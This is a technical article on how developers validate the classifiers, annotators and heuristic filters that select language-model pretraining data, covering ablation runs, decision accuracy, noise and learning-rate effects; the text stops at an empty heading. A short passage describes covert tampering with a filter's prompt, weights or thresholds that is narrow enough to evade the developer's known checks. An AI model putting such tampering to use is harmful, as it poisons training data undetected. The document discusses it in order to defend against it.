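# Validating the filters and annotators that select AI training data

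## What are auxiliary data models and how can they fail?

Auxiliary data models are models that developers use to prepare the training data of another model. Some select documents, some label them, and some write new text. Developers need them mainly for pretraining, the first and longest phase of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens. Most of that text comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that dates back to 2007. No team of people could read it all, so developers use smaller or cheaper models to sort it. Developers of image models do the same with captioned pictures. Any fault in an auxiliary model affects every model trained on its output.

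### One page on its way into the training data

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents every step that a web page, such as a hobbyist's guide to regreasing a bicycle hub, would go through to enter FineWeb. FineWeb is a public collection of 15 trillion tokens that the company Hugging Face drew from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. First a program extracts the readable text from the page's raw HTML and drops menus and other boilerplate. A blocklist of web addresses removes adult sites. A small language classifier then scores the text, and the page stays if its English score is at least 0.65.

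Heuristic rules are fixed tests that don't need a trained model. One FineWeb rule removes a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. Another removes a page if 67% or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. A hub guide with a long parts list could well fail the second rule.

Deduplication removes near copies. FineWeb's method, MinHash, breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words, boils these down to 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in any group. If two pages have a similarity of *s* on these runs, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. That comes to 77% at *s* = 0.75 and 98.8% at *s* = 0.85. One page from each cluster of duplicates survives, picked at random. (The order of the steps varies between pipelines, and FineWeb itself applies some of its rules after deduplication.)

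Pages that pass all these steps may then go through a quality classifier, a model that scores each document. The developer sets a threshold, trains on the documents that reach it and discards the rest. A false removal is a document that the filter discards even though it meets the filter's stated purpose.

In some recent pipelines, the score also determines how many times the model trains on a document. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the data behind an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and gives an example in which the bottom 40% of documents by quality are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. A wrong score can therefore discard a good document or repeat a bad one.

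### How developers build a quality classifier

A large language model could score every page directly, but *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) estimated that labelling one large web dataset this way would cost about $46 million at the prices of Google's Gemini Flash. Developers therefore have a large model label a sample and train a small classifier to imitate the labels.

The dataset in that estimate was FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb and the best-known product of this two-step method. Penedo's team asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to score 460,000 randomly sampled pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A model used this way is called an annotator. The prompt told it to add up points for each page. A page earns its first point for some basic information on educational topics, even if advertisements surround it, and its third if it suits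 educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula. The fifth goes to outstanding teaching material. The team directed the model towards school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts, and so made a choice about what counts as good text before any classifier existed.

The small classifier uses an existing embedding model to turn each page into a list of numbers. A linear regression then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The team fitted the regression on 410,000 of Llama's labels and held back 50,000 for testing. They rounded the predictions to whole numbers and kept pages that scored 3 or more, so a raw prediction of about 2.5 was enough. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of GPU time, and the filter kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

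On the held-back pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of selected pages that are right with the share of right pages that are selected, and a page counts as right here if Llama gave it at least a 3. The score therefore measures how closely the classifier agrees with Llama. If Llama misjudged a whole class of pages, a classifier that agreed with it perfectly would make the same mistakes and still score 100%.

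Longer chains of models lose more accuracy. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, used a large model to score about 6,000 documents and trained a mid-sized classifier on the results. The classifier matched the large model's score exactly 70.7% of the time and came within one point 93.9% of the time, but it was too slow, processing under 100 documents a second. About 480,000 of its keep-or-discard decisions were then used to train a third model, which was about 90 times faster. The third model agreed with the classifier on 94.4% of a fresh batch, but that figure doesn't account for the classifier's own mistakes.

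The loss of accuracy also varies by attribute. In *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026), the smallest classifier in the chain takes at most the first 512 tokens of a document as input. Its exact-match accuracy was 7.5% lower overall than that of the model it replaced. The gap was 2.1% for timeliness, which is often clear from the opening paragraphs, but 17.4% for document type, which may depend on the whole text.

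An old classifier can also influence the one that replaces it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes training a new quality classifier on several hundred thousand documents labelled by a strong language model. An earlier in-house classifier helped choose those documents, and the recipe that worked best gave extra weight to documents with middling or high scores. Although the recipe also included a share of documents in their natural proportions, those that the old classifier had wrongly scored lowest were less likely to be labelled by the model.

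The DCLM classifier, the other widely used English filter, needs no scoring prompt. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of wanted text and half unwanted. The wanted examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a dataset of instructions and responses, and from high-scoring posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The unwanted examples were a random sample of web text that had already passed heuristic rules. The classifier uses fastText, a text classification library, and scores a document based on its words and pairs of words.

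Because a random sample of the web also contains good pages, the DCLM classifier learns to recognize resemblance to answers and simple explanations. The bicycle guide might earn only a 2 for educational value and still rank high with this classifier. DCLM keeps the top 10% of whatever pool it receives, so a page that passes in a poor pool can fail in a better one. FineWeb-Edu instead uses a fixed score as its cut-off, so the share of pages it keeps can vary.

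Both classifiers date from 2024, and their use is still spreading. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) translated a sample of web text in 100 languages into English, scored it with both, and trained multilingual classifiers on the scores. Any quirk of the English originals could carry over to those languages. Developers also build filters from other companies' models. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's open Qwen models to filter data for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens.

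### How much depends on the scores

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reran the DCLM pipeline on a sample of about 670 million tokens from its original pool. The English filter alone left 28.2% of the tokens, and the full set of heuristic rules, including the English filter, left 13%. Deduplication and the quality classifier then cut this to 2.1% of the original sample, removing about five sixths of what the rules had kept.

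Other pipelines remove less in their final stage but still discard most of their data. Olmo 3 started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules and language filtering cut them to 38.7 billion, and deduplication cut them to 9.7 billion, all before any quality scoring. Reflection cut its English and technical web data from 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion, with classifier-based filters halving the data in the last step.

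Mohri and colleagues doubt that filtering will always be necessary. In their experiments, sufficiently large models that trained for long enough did better when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any filtered version. They estimate that, for the whole 240-trillion-token pool, training on unfiltered data would overtake rule-based filtering at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite. Until someone has that much compute, developers will keep using classifiers to select their training data.

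### Scores, labels and generated text

Calling a score "quality" can make it sound more reliable than it is. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality as a classifier's predicted usefulness for pretraining, which is a proxy for later benchmark results. An inaccurate score can cause a document to be wrongly removed or repeated.

Labels carry more detail than a single score. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) argue in *propella-1* that a single score mixes several dimensions of quality, so their models annotate each document on 18 properties, including intended audience and safety. Ettinger and colleagues used labels to sort Olmo 3's web text into 24 topics and then set each topic's share of the training mix, so a mislabelled page counts towards the wrong share. Their topic classifier was right on about 76% of a 20,000-document test set, but it found only 57.5%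 of the pages labelled as adult content. For their PDF collection, Google's Gemma 3 flagged personal information on the first page of each document, and rules based on such flags removed 4.9% of the documents remaining at that stage.

Generated text enters the training data directly. About 57 billion of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's second training stage come from sources marked as synthetic, such as maths problems, question-and-answer pairs and reasoning traces. Models that transcribe scanned pages also generate text for the training data. Reflection found that its transcription model sometimes repeated itself endlessly and sometimes produced text from a blank page. A reader can at least find faults like these in the text.

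### Error, bias and tampering

Random error follows no pattern. If a filter discards good pages at random, the developer loses data, but the remaining pages are much the same mix as before. Collecting more data can make up for the loss.

A systematically biased filter removes some kinds of documents more than others for reasons unrelated to its purpose. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier whose scores depended on document length. Removing long documents from the training examples of wanted text did not fix the bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also chose unwanted examples of matching length.

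The bias can favour some social groups over others. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the quality filter of OpenAI's GPT-3 and applied it to American high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate text from wealthier, urban and larger schools as high quality, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024).

Heuristic rules have the same problem. Reflection tested a standard set, at their usual settings, on the technical web text in its final data. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each of maths, code and science, about 1.8 trillion in total.

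Whether a skew counts as a fault depends on what the filter was for. FineWeb-Edu contains proportionally less about business, entertainment and travel than FineWeb does, as expected in an educational dataset. Problems arise when developers use a filter for a purpose it wasn't built for. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) showed that quality filters left most toxic text in place, so a developer who relied on one for safety would still be training on most of that text.

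Tampering is a deliberate, concealed change to an auxiliary data model that alters which data it keeps, labels or writes. Someone could tamper with the annotator's prompt, the labelled sample, the classifier's weights, the threshold or the stored scores. The result may look just like bias, with one kind of document missing more often than it should be. But a tamperer chooses the pattern, and could choose one narrow enough to evade the checks that the developer is known to run.

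### Why missing data is hard to notice

Anyone can question a finished model, but nobody downstream sees the documents that a filter wrongly removed, and the model can't identify them. For example, Li, Zeller and colleagues filtered LittleLearner's training data down to elementary school material, then asked the model what Schrödinger's cat is. It answered that this is a cat with two faces, which a reader would take for an ordinary mistake. The researchers could trace the answer to the filtering only because they knew what they had removed and had trained a second model on unfiltered data, which answered correctly.

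Most developers have no such twin at full scale. Any gap could also have an innocent explanation: the crawler may never have fetched the pages, an earlier rule may have dropped them, or few people may have written about the subject. Olmo 3's pipeline removed about 243 billion documents before quality scoring, so a million false removals on a single subject would make up only about four in every million discards.

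### The checks

The most common check is the ablation run, in which a developer trains small models that differ only in the data filter and compares their benchmark results. Because these results may not hold for large models, researchers also measure decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs for which the better dataset in small runs is also the better one in large runs. Training a model on the discarded data shows whether the filter removed something useful. People can also read samples of kept and rejected documents to judge whether the filter works as intended. They can use statistics to calculate how many discards they must read to have a good chance of finding a removal pattern of a given size. Running several classifiers over the same documents identifies the pages they score differently. A paired-input test scores two versions of a text that differ in one feature, such as length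 or dialect, to see whether that feature changes the score. For generated text, researchers test for trait transmission, in which a model picks up a behaviour from training data that contains no mention of it. Score provenance is the record of which model version, code, settings and input produced each score. If a developer publishes its dataset, outsiders can audit what the filters let through.

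## How does a small training run test a filter?

Few developers could afford to test a filter by training two full-size models, one with it and one without. Building the base model took over 90% of the computing for Olmo 3, according to Ettinger and colleagues. Developers therefore compare filters on small models and assume that the one that works best will also suit a large model, which isn't always true.

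### The steps of a comparison

A comparison between two ablation runs has four steps:

1. Prepare one version of the dataset with the filter and one without it.
2. Draw the same number of tokens at random from each version.
3. Train a model on each sample, with the same architecture, size and settings.
4. Test both models on the same benchmarks and compare their average scores.

Because the models differ only in their data, any difference too large to be chance must come from the filter.

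Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a web report on how the company built the dataset of the same name, provides a full worked example. The test models had 1.82 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, though the accompanying paper gives 1.71 billion. Most comparisons used about 28 billion tokens, close to the most efficient amount for a model of that size. The team then confirmed the gains from its filtering steps with runs of 350 billion tokens.

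To reduce the effect of chance, Penedo and colleagues trained two models on each version of the data, using different random samples and different starting weights, and averaged their scores. A small model can only guess at the answers to a hard test, whatever its training data, so they looked for benchmarks on which scores beat random guessing. Scores also had to rise fairly steadily during training and vary little between samples of the same dataset. They settled on eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage), PIQA (practical knowledge of everyday objects), ARC (school science) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). To save time, they used no more than 1,000 questions from each of the longer benchmarks.

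This process produced the heuristic rules that might remove the bicycle hub guide. Penedo's team drew up 16 candidate rules, tested them in 28-billion-token runs and kept the three that raised the aggregate score most. Together, the three removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the score by about 1%.

Since both models train on the same number of tokens, the comparison doesn't penalise a filter for discarding a lot of text. Developers have to weigh that loss separately. The team also tested rules from C4, an older web dataset, and found that dropping every line without closing punctuation gave the biggest single gain on the HellaSwag benchmark. They rejected that rule because it removed about 30% of all tokens.

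### What a run costs

A standard estimate of the computing in a training run, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) uses to compare models, is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. A standard FineWeb run therefore takes 6 × 1.82 billion parameters × 28 billion tokens, or about 3 × 10²⁰ operations.

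| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, smallest scale | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| FineWeb, standard run | 1.82 billion | 28 billion | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| FineWeb, confirmation run | 1.82 billion | 350 billion | 3.8 × 10²¹ |
| DCLM, largest scale | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1 × 10²² |
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

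Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 3,500 times as much computation as one standard FineWeb run. The largest training run that Mohri and colleagues cite used around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than a million times as many as a FineWeb run.

Small runs can still take a lot of compute in total. Hugging Face used the same method to compare the 96 Common Crawl snapshots, training two models on about 27 billion tokens from each. The 192 runs took more than 60,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or a little over 300 hours each. Some snapshots were far better training data than others, but the team couldn't find a conclusive explanation.

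### Comparing one filter with another

Li and colleagues designed DCLM for comparing datasets. They fixed a training recipe at each of five scales, so that researchers who use it change only the data. Their main measure, CORE, averages 22 tasks that give a steady signal even for small models. It adjusts each task's accuracy for guessing:

adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

A model that correctly answers 55% of four-option questions scores 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40, or 40 on the scale the team reports.

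The first comparisons used models with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 28.8 billion tokens. Data that had only been filtered with heuristic rules and deduplicated gave a CORE score of 27.5. The best method, a fastText classifier, raised this to 30.2. Asking a language model whether each document was useful gave 28.6, and keeping text that a small language model predicted well gave 29.0.

Three of the seven methods scored below the baseline. One kept the pages that other pages were most likely to link to, and scored 26.1. Another was a linear classifier on top of an embedding model, the same basic design as FineWeb-Edu's classifier but with different training examples. It scored 27.2, which is 0.3 points below the baseline. That gap could easily be chance, and the team lacked the computing power to study how much results vary between random seeds. Still, a filter that sounds sensible may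 bring no measurable benefit.

DCLM then varied the fastText classifier, training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. EXTENDED is the average score across all 53 DCLM tasks, also adjusted for guessing.

| Examples of wanted text | Share kept | CORE | MMLU | EXTENDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and simple explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| Instructions and simple explanations | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
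| Instructions and simple explanations | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| Wikipedia, books and other web text | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |

Replacing the instruction-style examples with Wikipedia lowered the CORE score by 5.3 points, while doubling the share of documents kept lowered it by 2.3. Someone choosing between the two sets of examples by reading samples might well have picked Wikipedia as the better model of good writing.

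The best threshold depends on which tasks are scored. Keeping 10% of documents clearly scored best on CORE, but keeping 15% did equally well on the full set of tasks. MMLU is little help in choosing a threshold, because random guessing on its four-option questions would score about 25%.

Hugging Face faced a similar choice with FineWeb-Edu. In runs of 8 billion tokens, thresholds above 3 improved results on benchmarks that need knowledge and reasoning but made results much worse on HellaSwag and PIQA. The team chose 3 as a compromise. A 350-billion-token run later supported that choice, except for a slight drop on HellaSwag.

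A result may also depend on the rest of the training data. Li's team replaced a third of the web text with sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. This raised the CORE score of a model trained on C4 from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered the score of a model trained on DCLM's filtered data from 31.1 to 29.5. The team had the resources to test its design choices only one at a time, so it may have missed combinations that work better.

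### Testing data late in training

Another test takes less compute because it starts from a model that has already done most of its training. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with about 1.2 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. To test a dataset, they continued training that model on another 10 billion tokens, 30% from the new dataset and 70% from the usual mix. For comparison, they continued training the same model on the usual mix alone. During this phase, called annealing, they lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model.

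One such test takes about 110 hours on an H100, compared with 1,200 hours for training a similar model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. This saving of about 91% leaves out the time needed to train the starting model, which would be about 13,000 hours for 1.1 trillion tokens at the same rate per token. A developer who had to train that model just for testing would need about 12 tests to make up the time, while one who already has a suitable model saves time from the first test. The method also works for datasets too small to train a model from scratch.

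Wang and colleagues checked the method by comparing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu in both ways. On each of eight benchmarks, the same dataset did better in both tests. FineWeb-Edu's average lead was about 2.9 points in training from scratch but only 0.3 points in the late test. The paper gives 2.0 for training from scratch, which doesn't match its figures for the eight benchmarks. The team used different evaluation software for each test, so the sizes of the leads aren't strictly comparable. Still, a smaller lead is expected in the late test, because the new dataset supplied only 3 billion of the more than 1.1 trillion tokens the model had seen. Small differences are also harder to distinguish from chance.

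Late tests can also fail to reveal gaps that a filter creates, because the starting model has already learned from a broad mix of text, which may include the kinds of pages that the filter removes. It could therefore do well on a subject that a model trained only on the filtered data would never have learned.

### How developers combine the tests

Ettinger's team used late tests called microanneals to choose data for Olmo 3's second training stage. A standard microanneal trains on 5 billion tokens from a candidate dataset and 5 billion tokens of web text, and the team compares the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, they tested 25 sources in 80 microanneals and kept five. They also rejected four sets of synthetic text from Nvidia's Nemotron collection because these performed worse than natural text.

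Microanneals can also show how best to use a classifier's scores. With code scored for educational value, the team got better results by sampling at random from the top-scoring fifth, with extra weight on some score bands, than by using unfiltered code or taking only the highest-scoring files.

Sources that help individually may not help together, so the team also ran five rounds of larger tests, each on complete mixes of 100 billion tokens. They then briefly trained the resulting models to follow instructions, to check that the gains would carry over to a finished assistant.

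A developer who chooses data by benchmark results may, after many rounds, end up with data that suits those benchmarks and little else. Ettinger's team spread its decisions over 43 tasks and set aside four other benchmarks that it didn't run on Olmo 3 until after the release. For its smallest models, which can only guess on many tests, it measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. That probability can rise well before the model starts to answer correctly.

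Other developers use both kinds of test. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* describes training models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then running late tests on models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. All the training took about 33,000 H100 hours. The filter based on FineWeb-Edu beat data without a quality classifier by 2.9 points in the smallest models but by only 0.3 points in the largest. The filter based on DCLM did best in both larger models but not in the smallest. The model size, type of test and mix of languages all changed together, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

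### What the average score leaves out

An ablation run measures a filter's average effect on the tasks the developer chose, so scores on some tasks can fall while the average rises. When Wang's team trained models from scratch, using FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised scores on the easier ARC questions by 10.8 points. It lowered scores by 2.8 points on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and by 1.2 points on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge.

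Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Chinese in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*. A multilingual classifier raised the average over 13 benchmarks from 40.2% to 42.4%, but the score on one set of Chinese exam questions fell from 36.2% to 34.6%.

Abilities that small models lack are hard to test in small training runs. The researchers who adapted the English classifiers left CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, out of their smaller runs because the scores were too erratic. Their largest models scored 59.3% on CulturalBench when the classifier selecting the data was trained only on English text, and 61.6% when it was trained on many languages. Small models had shown a gap of less than one point on a different test, of regional knowledge, so a developer who had run only those models would have had little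 reason to suspect a problem.

Researchers also left some subjects out of their tests. Li's team didn't measure fairness, safety or performance in languages other than English. Penedo's team used only academic benchmarks and noted that tests closer to how people use language models might be more reliable.

A good result also doesn't explain why a filter works. When Turki and colleagues filtered French web pages with a classifier trained only on Nordic languages, the resulting model had a higher average score than when they used a classifier trained on French. They couldn't tell whether the Nordic classifier had learned to recognise well-reasoned text or only formatting that its training examples shared.

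Ablation runs don't identify false removals either. A benchmark score falls only if the missing pages would have helped the model answer the benchmark's questions, so a filter could discard every bicycle repair guide and still raise the score.

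## When do small training runs give the wrong verdict?

Developers who test filters on small models assume that the filter that works best there will also work best on a large model. Researchers can measure how often this is true only by also training large models on every candidate dataset, which is so expensive that the main studies stop at about 1 billion parameters.

### Decision accuracy

Decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs on which small and large runs agree, depends on each dataset's score in the small runs, *s*, and in the large ones, *L*:

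decision accuracy = (number of pairs where *s*(A) − *s*(B) has the same sign as *L*(A) − *L*(B)) ÷ (number of pairs)

Suppose a developer tests three datasets and gets these scores:

| Dataset | Small-run score | Large-run score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 60 |
| B | 42 | 58 |
| C | 38 | 55 |

The small runs correctly rank A and B above C, but they wrongly rank B above A. Two of the three pairs are right, so decision accuracy is 67%, compared with an average of 50% for guessing. A developer who trusted these runs would choose B and lose two points. If the runs had instead swapped B and C, the developer would have chosen A and lost nothing, but decision accuracy would still be 67% because it depends only on how many pairs are ranked correctly, not on the points lost.

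*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured decision accuracy on 25 datasets, including C4, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, and variants that differ only in the quality classifier or its threshold. The team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each dataset, using three random seeds for each combination to set the starting weights and data order. This produced 1,050 models, though some of the repeat runs stopped early. The work took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips, and the team released all the models so that others could test prediction methods on them.

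The team ranked 25 datasets by the average score of 150-million-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. In about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, the higher-ranked dataset was also the better one at 1 billion parameters, so the ranking was wrong for about 60 pairs. Each small run used about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run.

That is a 50-fold jump in compute, and developers often rely on much larger jumps. The biggest DataDecide models took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly 1,500 times fewer than Olmo 3 32B's pretraining. Decision accuracy could well be lower across a gap that large.

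Magnusson's team tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, and none beat ranking the datasets at a single size with the same amount of computing. This is a little surprising, because a single size can't show that a dataset starts behind and later catches up. The team often saw trends cross in this way, but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

### How much scores vary by chance

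Some wrong verdicts come from chance. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some datasets, scores on individual benchmarks had a standard deviation of up to 2 points across 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seed.

If each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points. Assuming the noise follows a bell curve, a filter that is truly 1 point better would lose a single comparison about 36% of the time. Averaging three runs per dataset would cut this to 27%, and reaching 5% would take about 22. An average over many benchmarks varies less, so a 1-point lead in that average is stronger evidence than a 1-point lead on one test. Noise of this size could also hide the effect of a small deliberate change to a filter.

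*ReScraper* (2026), which describes a model that extracts and cleans web text, gives a good example of checking results across random seeds. The paper compares five models with 400 million parameters trained on its own dataset with five trained on a rival dataset, UltraX. The ReScraper models averaged 15.4 on a benchmark suite and the UltraX models averaged 14.2, with standard deviations of about 0.4. The worst ReScraper model scored 14.8 and the best UltraX model scored 14.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Because of the cost, the paper reports this check only for its smallest model size.

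Some selection methods draw a random sample of documents, which adds another source of variation to the results. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) kept the training seed fixed and redrew the sample three times. The standard deviation of average scores was up to 0.56 points, about the same as when only the training seed changed. The methods ranked the same in every draw, but a developer comparing methods with closer scores would need to repeat both the draw and the training.

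### Choosing what to measure

Noise matters less on a benchmark where different datasets produce very different scores. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares noise with the spread in scores between datasets for each benchmark, using 25 models trained on different data and ten more that differ only in starting weights and data order. HellaSwag scores barely fluctuate during training, but they also differ little between datasets. Scores on the harder ARC questions vary more in both respects.

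In DataDecide, small training runs tested on the easier ARC questions gave useful predictions about the large models, using 100,000 times less computing than those models needed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than chance until the team used partly trained versions of the large models.

Researchers can also measure the probability that a small model gives to correct answers, as Ettinger's team did for Olmo 3. Suppose better data raises this probability from 10% to 20% on one question, while a wrong answer stays at 25%. The model still gets the question wrong, but the measure shows the improvement.

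Magnusson's team tested how much it helps to score small runs by answer probabilities instead of accuracy. With probabilities, runs that used 0.01% of the large models' compute picked the right winner more than 80% of the time on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with 10 million parameters. Accuracy was almost useless for the programming tests at small sizes. On two mathematics tests, results stayed close to chance with either measure. Once the small runs used more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy tended to be the better guide.

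Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had a large model write worked solutions to benchmark questions, then fed these to small models and recorded how well each model predicted each next token. Even when small models can't solve a problem, they may differ in how well they predict the steps of a good solution. The team calculated 80 different scores from these predictions. The score that ranked datasets best was the share of tokens that were among the small model's top five guesses, with common tokens counting for more.

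On the DataDecide models, this score reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about 0.001% of the target compute. Benchmark accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to match it. But the team picked the best of 80 scores after seeing which ones matched the known ranking, and a developer with new datasets wouldn't have that ranking. In a separate experiment on ranking finished models, the best single score had an average rank correlation of 0.62 when the team chose it using all the results, but only 0.54 when they chose it using other tasks. (A rank correlation of 1 means identical order, and 0 means no relationship.) Patel and colleagues also haven't shown that the method can choose training data for hard reasoning tasks, because no comparable set of models exists to test this.

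### A small change of learning rate can reverse the result

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that comparing datasets is less useful when every model is trained with the same settings. (This is not Wang's Ultra-FineWeb team.) Engineers tune the settings to the chosen dataset before a large run, so the better dataset is the one that does best with its own best settings. A comparison at one fixed setting may favour the worse dataset.

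The learning rate mattered most. When models with 125 million parameters were trained at one common learning rate, DCLM gave better results than a version of DCLM with stricter removal of repetitive text, both on benchmarks and in predicting unseen text. At a slightly higher learning rate, the stricter version did better on both.

Wang's team explains the reversal by looking at a single training step. Training aims to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. For a learning rate η, the change in loss on test text after one step is approximately:

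change in loss ≈ −η*a* + ½η²*b*

The first-order term contains *a*, which measures how well the step's direction matches the one that would most reduce loss on the test text. The second-order term contains *b*, which measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. A step in a good direction can overshoot if the loss curves sharply.

In an invented example, dataset A has *a* = 2 and *b* = 10, and dataset B has *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 4. At η = 0.1, A changes the loss by −0.15 and B by −0.13, so A is better. At η = 0.2, A changes it by −0.20 and B by −0.22, so B is better. The order switches at η = 1/6. As the learning rate falls, the *b* term shrinks much faster than the *a* term because it depends on η², and at very low rates only *a* matters. The team found that ranking datasets by the *a* term gives nearly the same order in small and large models.

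They therefore suggest comparing datasets at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The resulting models are poor, but they are only for comparison. To test the idea, they built 23 datasets that differed in their mix of sources, their quality filtering, or how strictly repetition was removed. They ranked the datasets with small models, then trained models of 774 million and 1 billion parameters on each, trying a range of settings to find the best. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

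At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small models and the tuned 774-million-parameter models was below 0.75. At rates under 10⁻⁴, it rose above 0.92 for all three types of small model, and results varied less between seeds. With low learning rates, the rankings held up well when the team changed the batch size (how much text the model processes per step) or trained on up to eight times as many tokens per parameter.

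If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.75 corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 78%, and 0.92 to about 88%, which makes these figures easier to compare with DataDecide's. Both studies therefore suggest that ordinary small runs get about one pair in five wrong. The studies use different standards for the right answer, because DataDecide trained its large models, like its small ones, at fixed settings. Wang and colleagues point out that tuning each large model might change DataDecide's ranking.

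In one example about quality filtering, they mixed web text that an older filter had scored well with text it had scored worst, in six proportions. At a high learning rate, the mix with 70% better-scored text appeared best, but after tuning, the 50% mix was best. A developer who tested only at the high rate would have overestimated how strict the filter should be.

The low-rate method mostly measures how closely a dataset matches the test text, so its results depend heavily on which test text is used. Most of the team's results use the Pile, an older collection of text from many sources, and ten of the 23 datasets were mixes drawn from it. The method also improved the rankings on most benchmarks, but loss and benchmark scores don't always agree. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, stricter filtering generally raised scores on the easier ARC questions, but with most of the filters tested,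 it eventually made models worse at predicting the texts used as examples of good writing.

### Larger models need less filtering

Even a perfectly reliable comparison at one size can mislead, because the best threshold may change with the amount of computing. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested this with a filter that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. Its authors kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of the data and estimated which share would be best at each budget. The answer was 3% at 10²⁰ operations, 10% at around 10²² and 30% at 10²³. They summarised the trend as:

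best percentage to keep ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵ × (operations)^0.25

By this formula, a developer should keep about 5% of the data for a standard FineWeb test run but 41% for a model trained with as much compute as Olmo 3 32B. The threshold that works best in small runs would therefore discard most of the data the large model could use.

The formula's exact numbers are uncertain because the runs behind it went up to only 6 × 10²¹ operations, and because it assumes that developers increase model size and training data together. When model size stayed fixed and training ran longer, the best share rose much more slowly. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found no clear trend of this kind after allowing for noise.

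Mohri and colleagues make the case for using no filter at all. They asked how good a model could get from each dataset with no limit on computing. They made five filtered versions of their 670-million-token sample. Three versions each used a single test, for English, for repetition or for common English words. The other two used the full set of heuristic rules, and one of these also used DCLM's deduplication and quality classifier. They then trained models of different sizes for as long as it helped, repeating the data many times.

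Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on most of the five filtered versions, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. With 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually did better than those trained on any of the filtered versions. Loss was measured on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts, so the test didn't favour raw web text.

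This is probably because a large model has enough capacity to learn from messy pages without harming what it learns from good ones. The team also tested adding documents whose words they had shuffled into random order, which still show which words tend to appear together. A model with 15 million parameters got worse. After enough training, one with 330 million parameters did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except in the most extreme mix, where the shuffled text was eight times the size of the original sample.

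### How far the no-filter result extends

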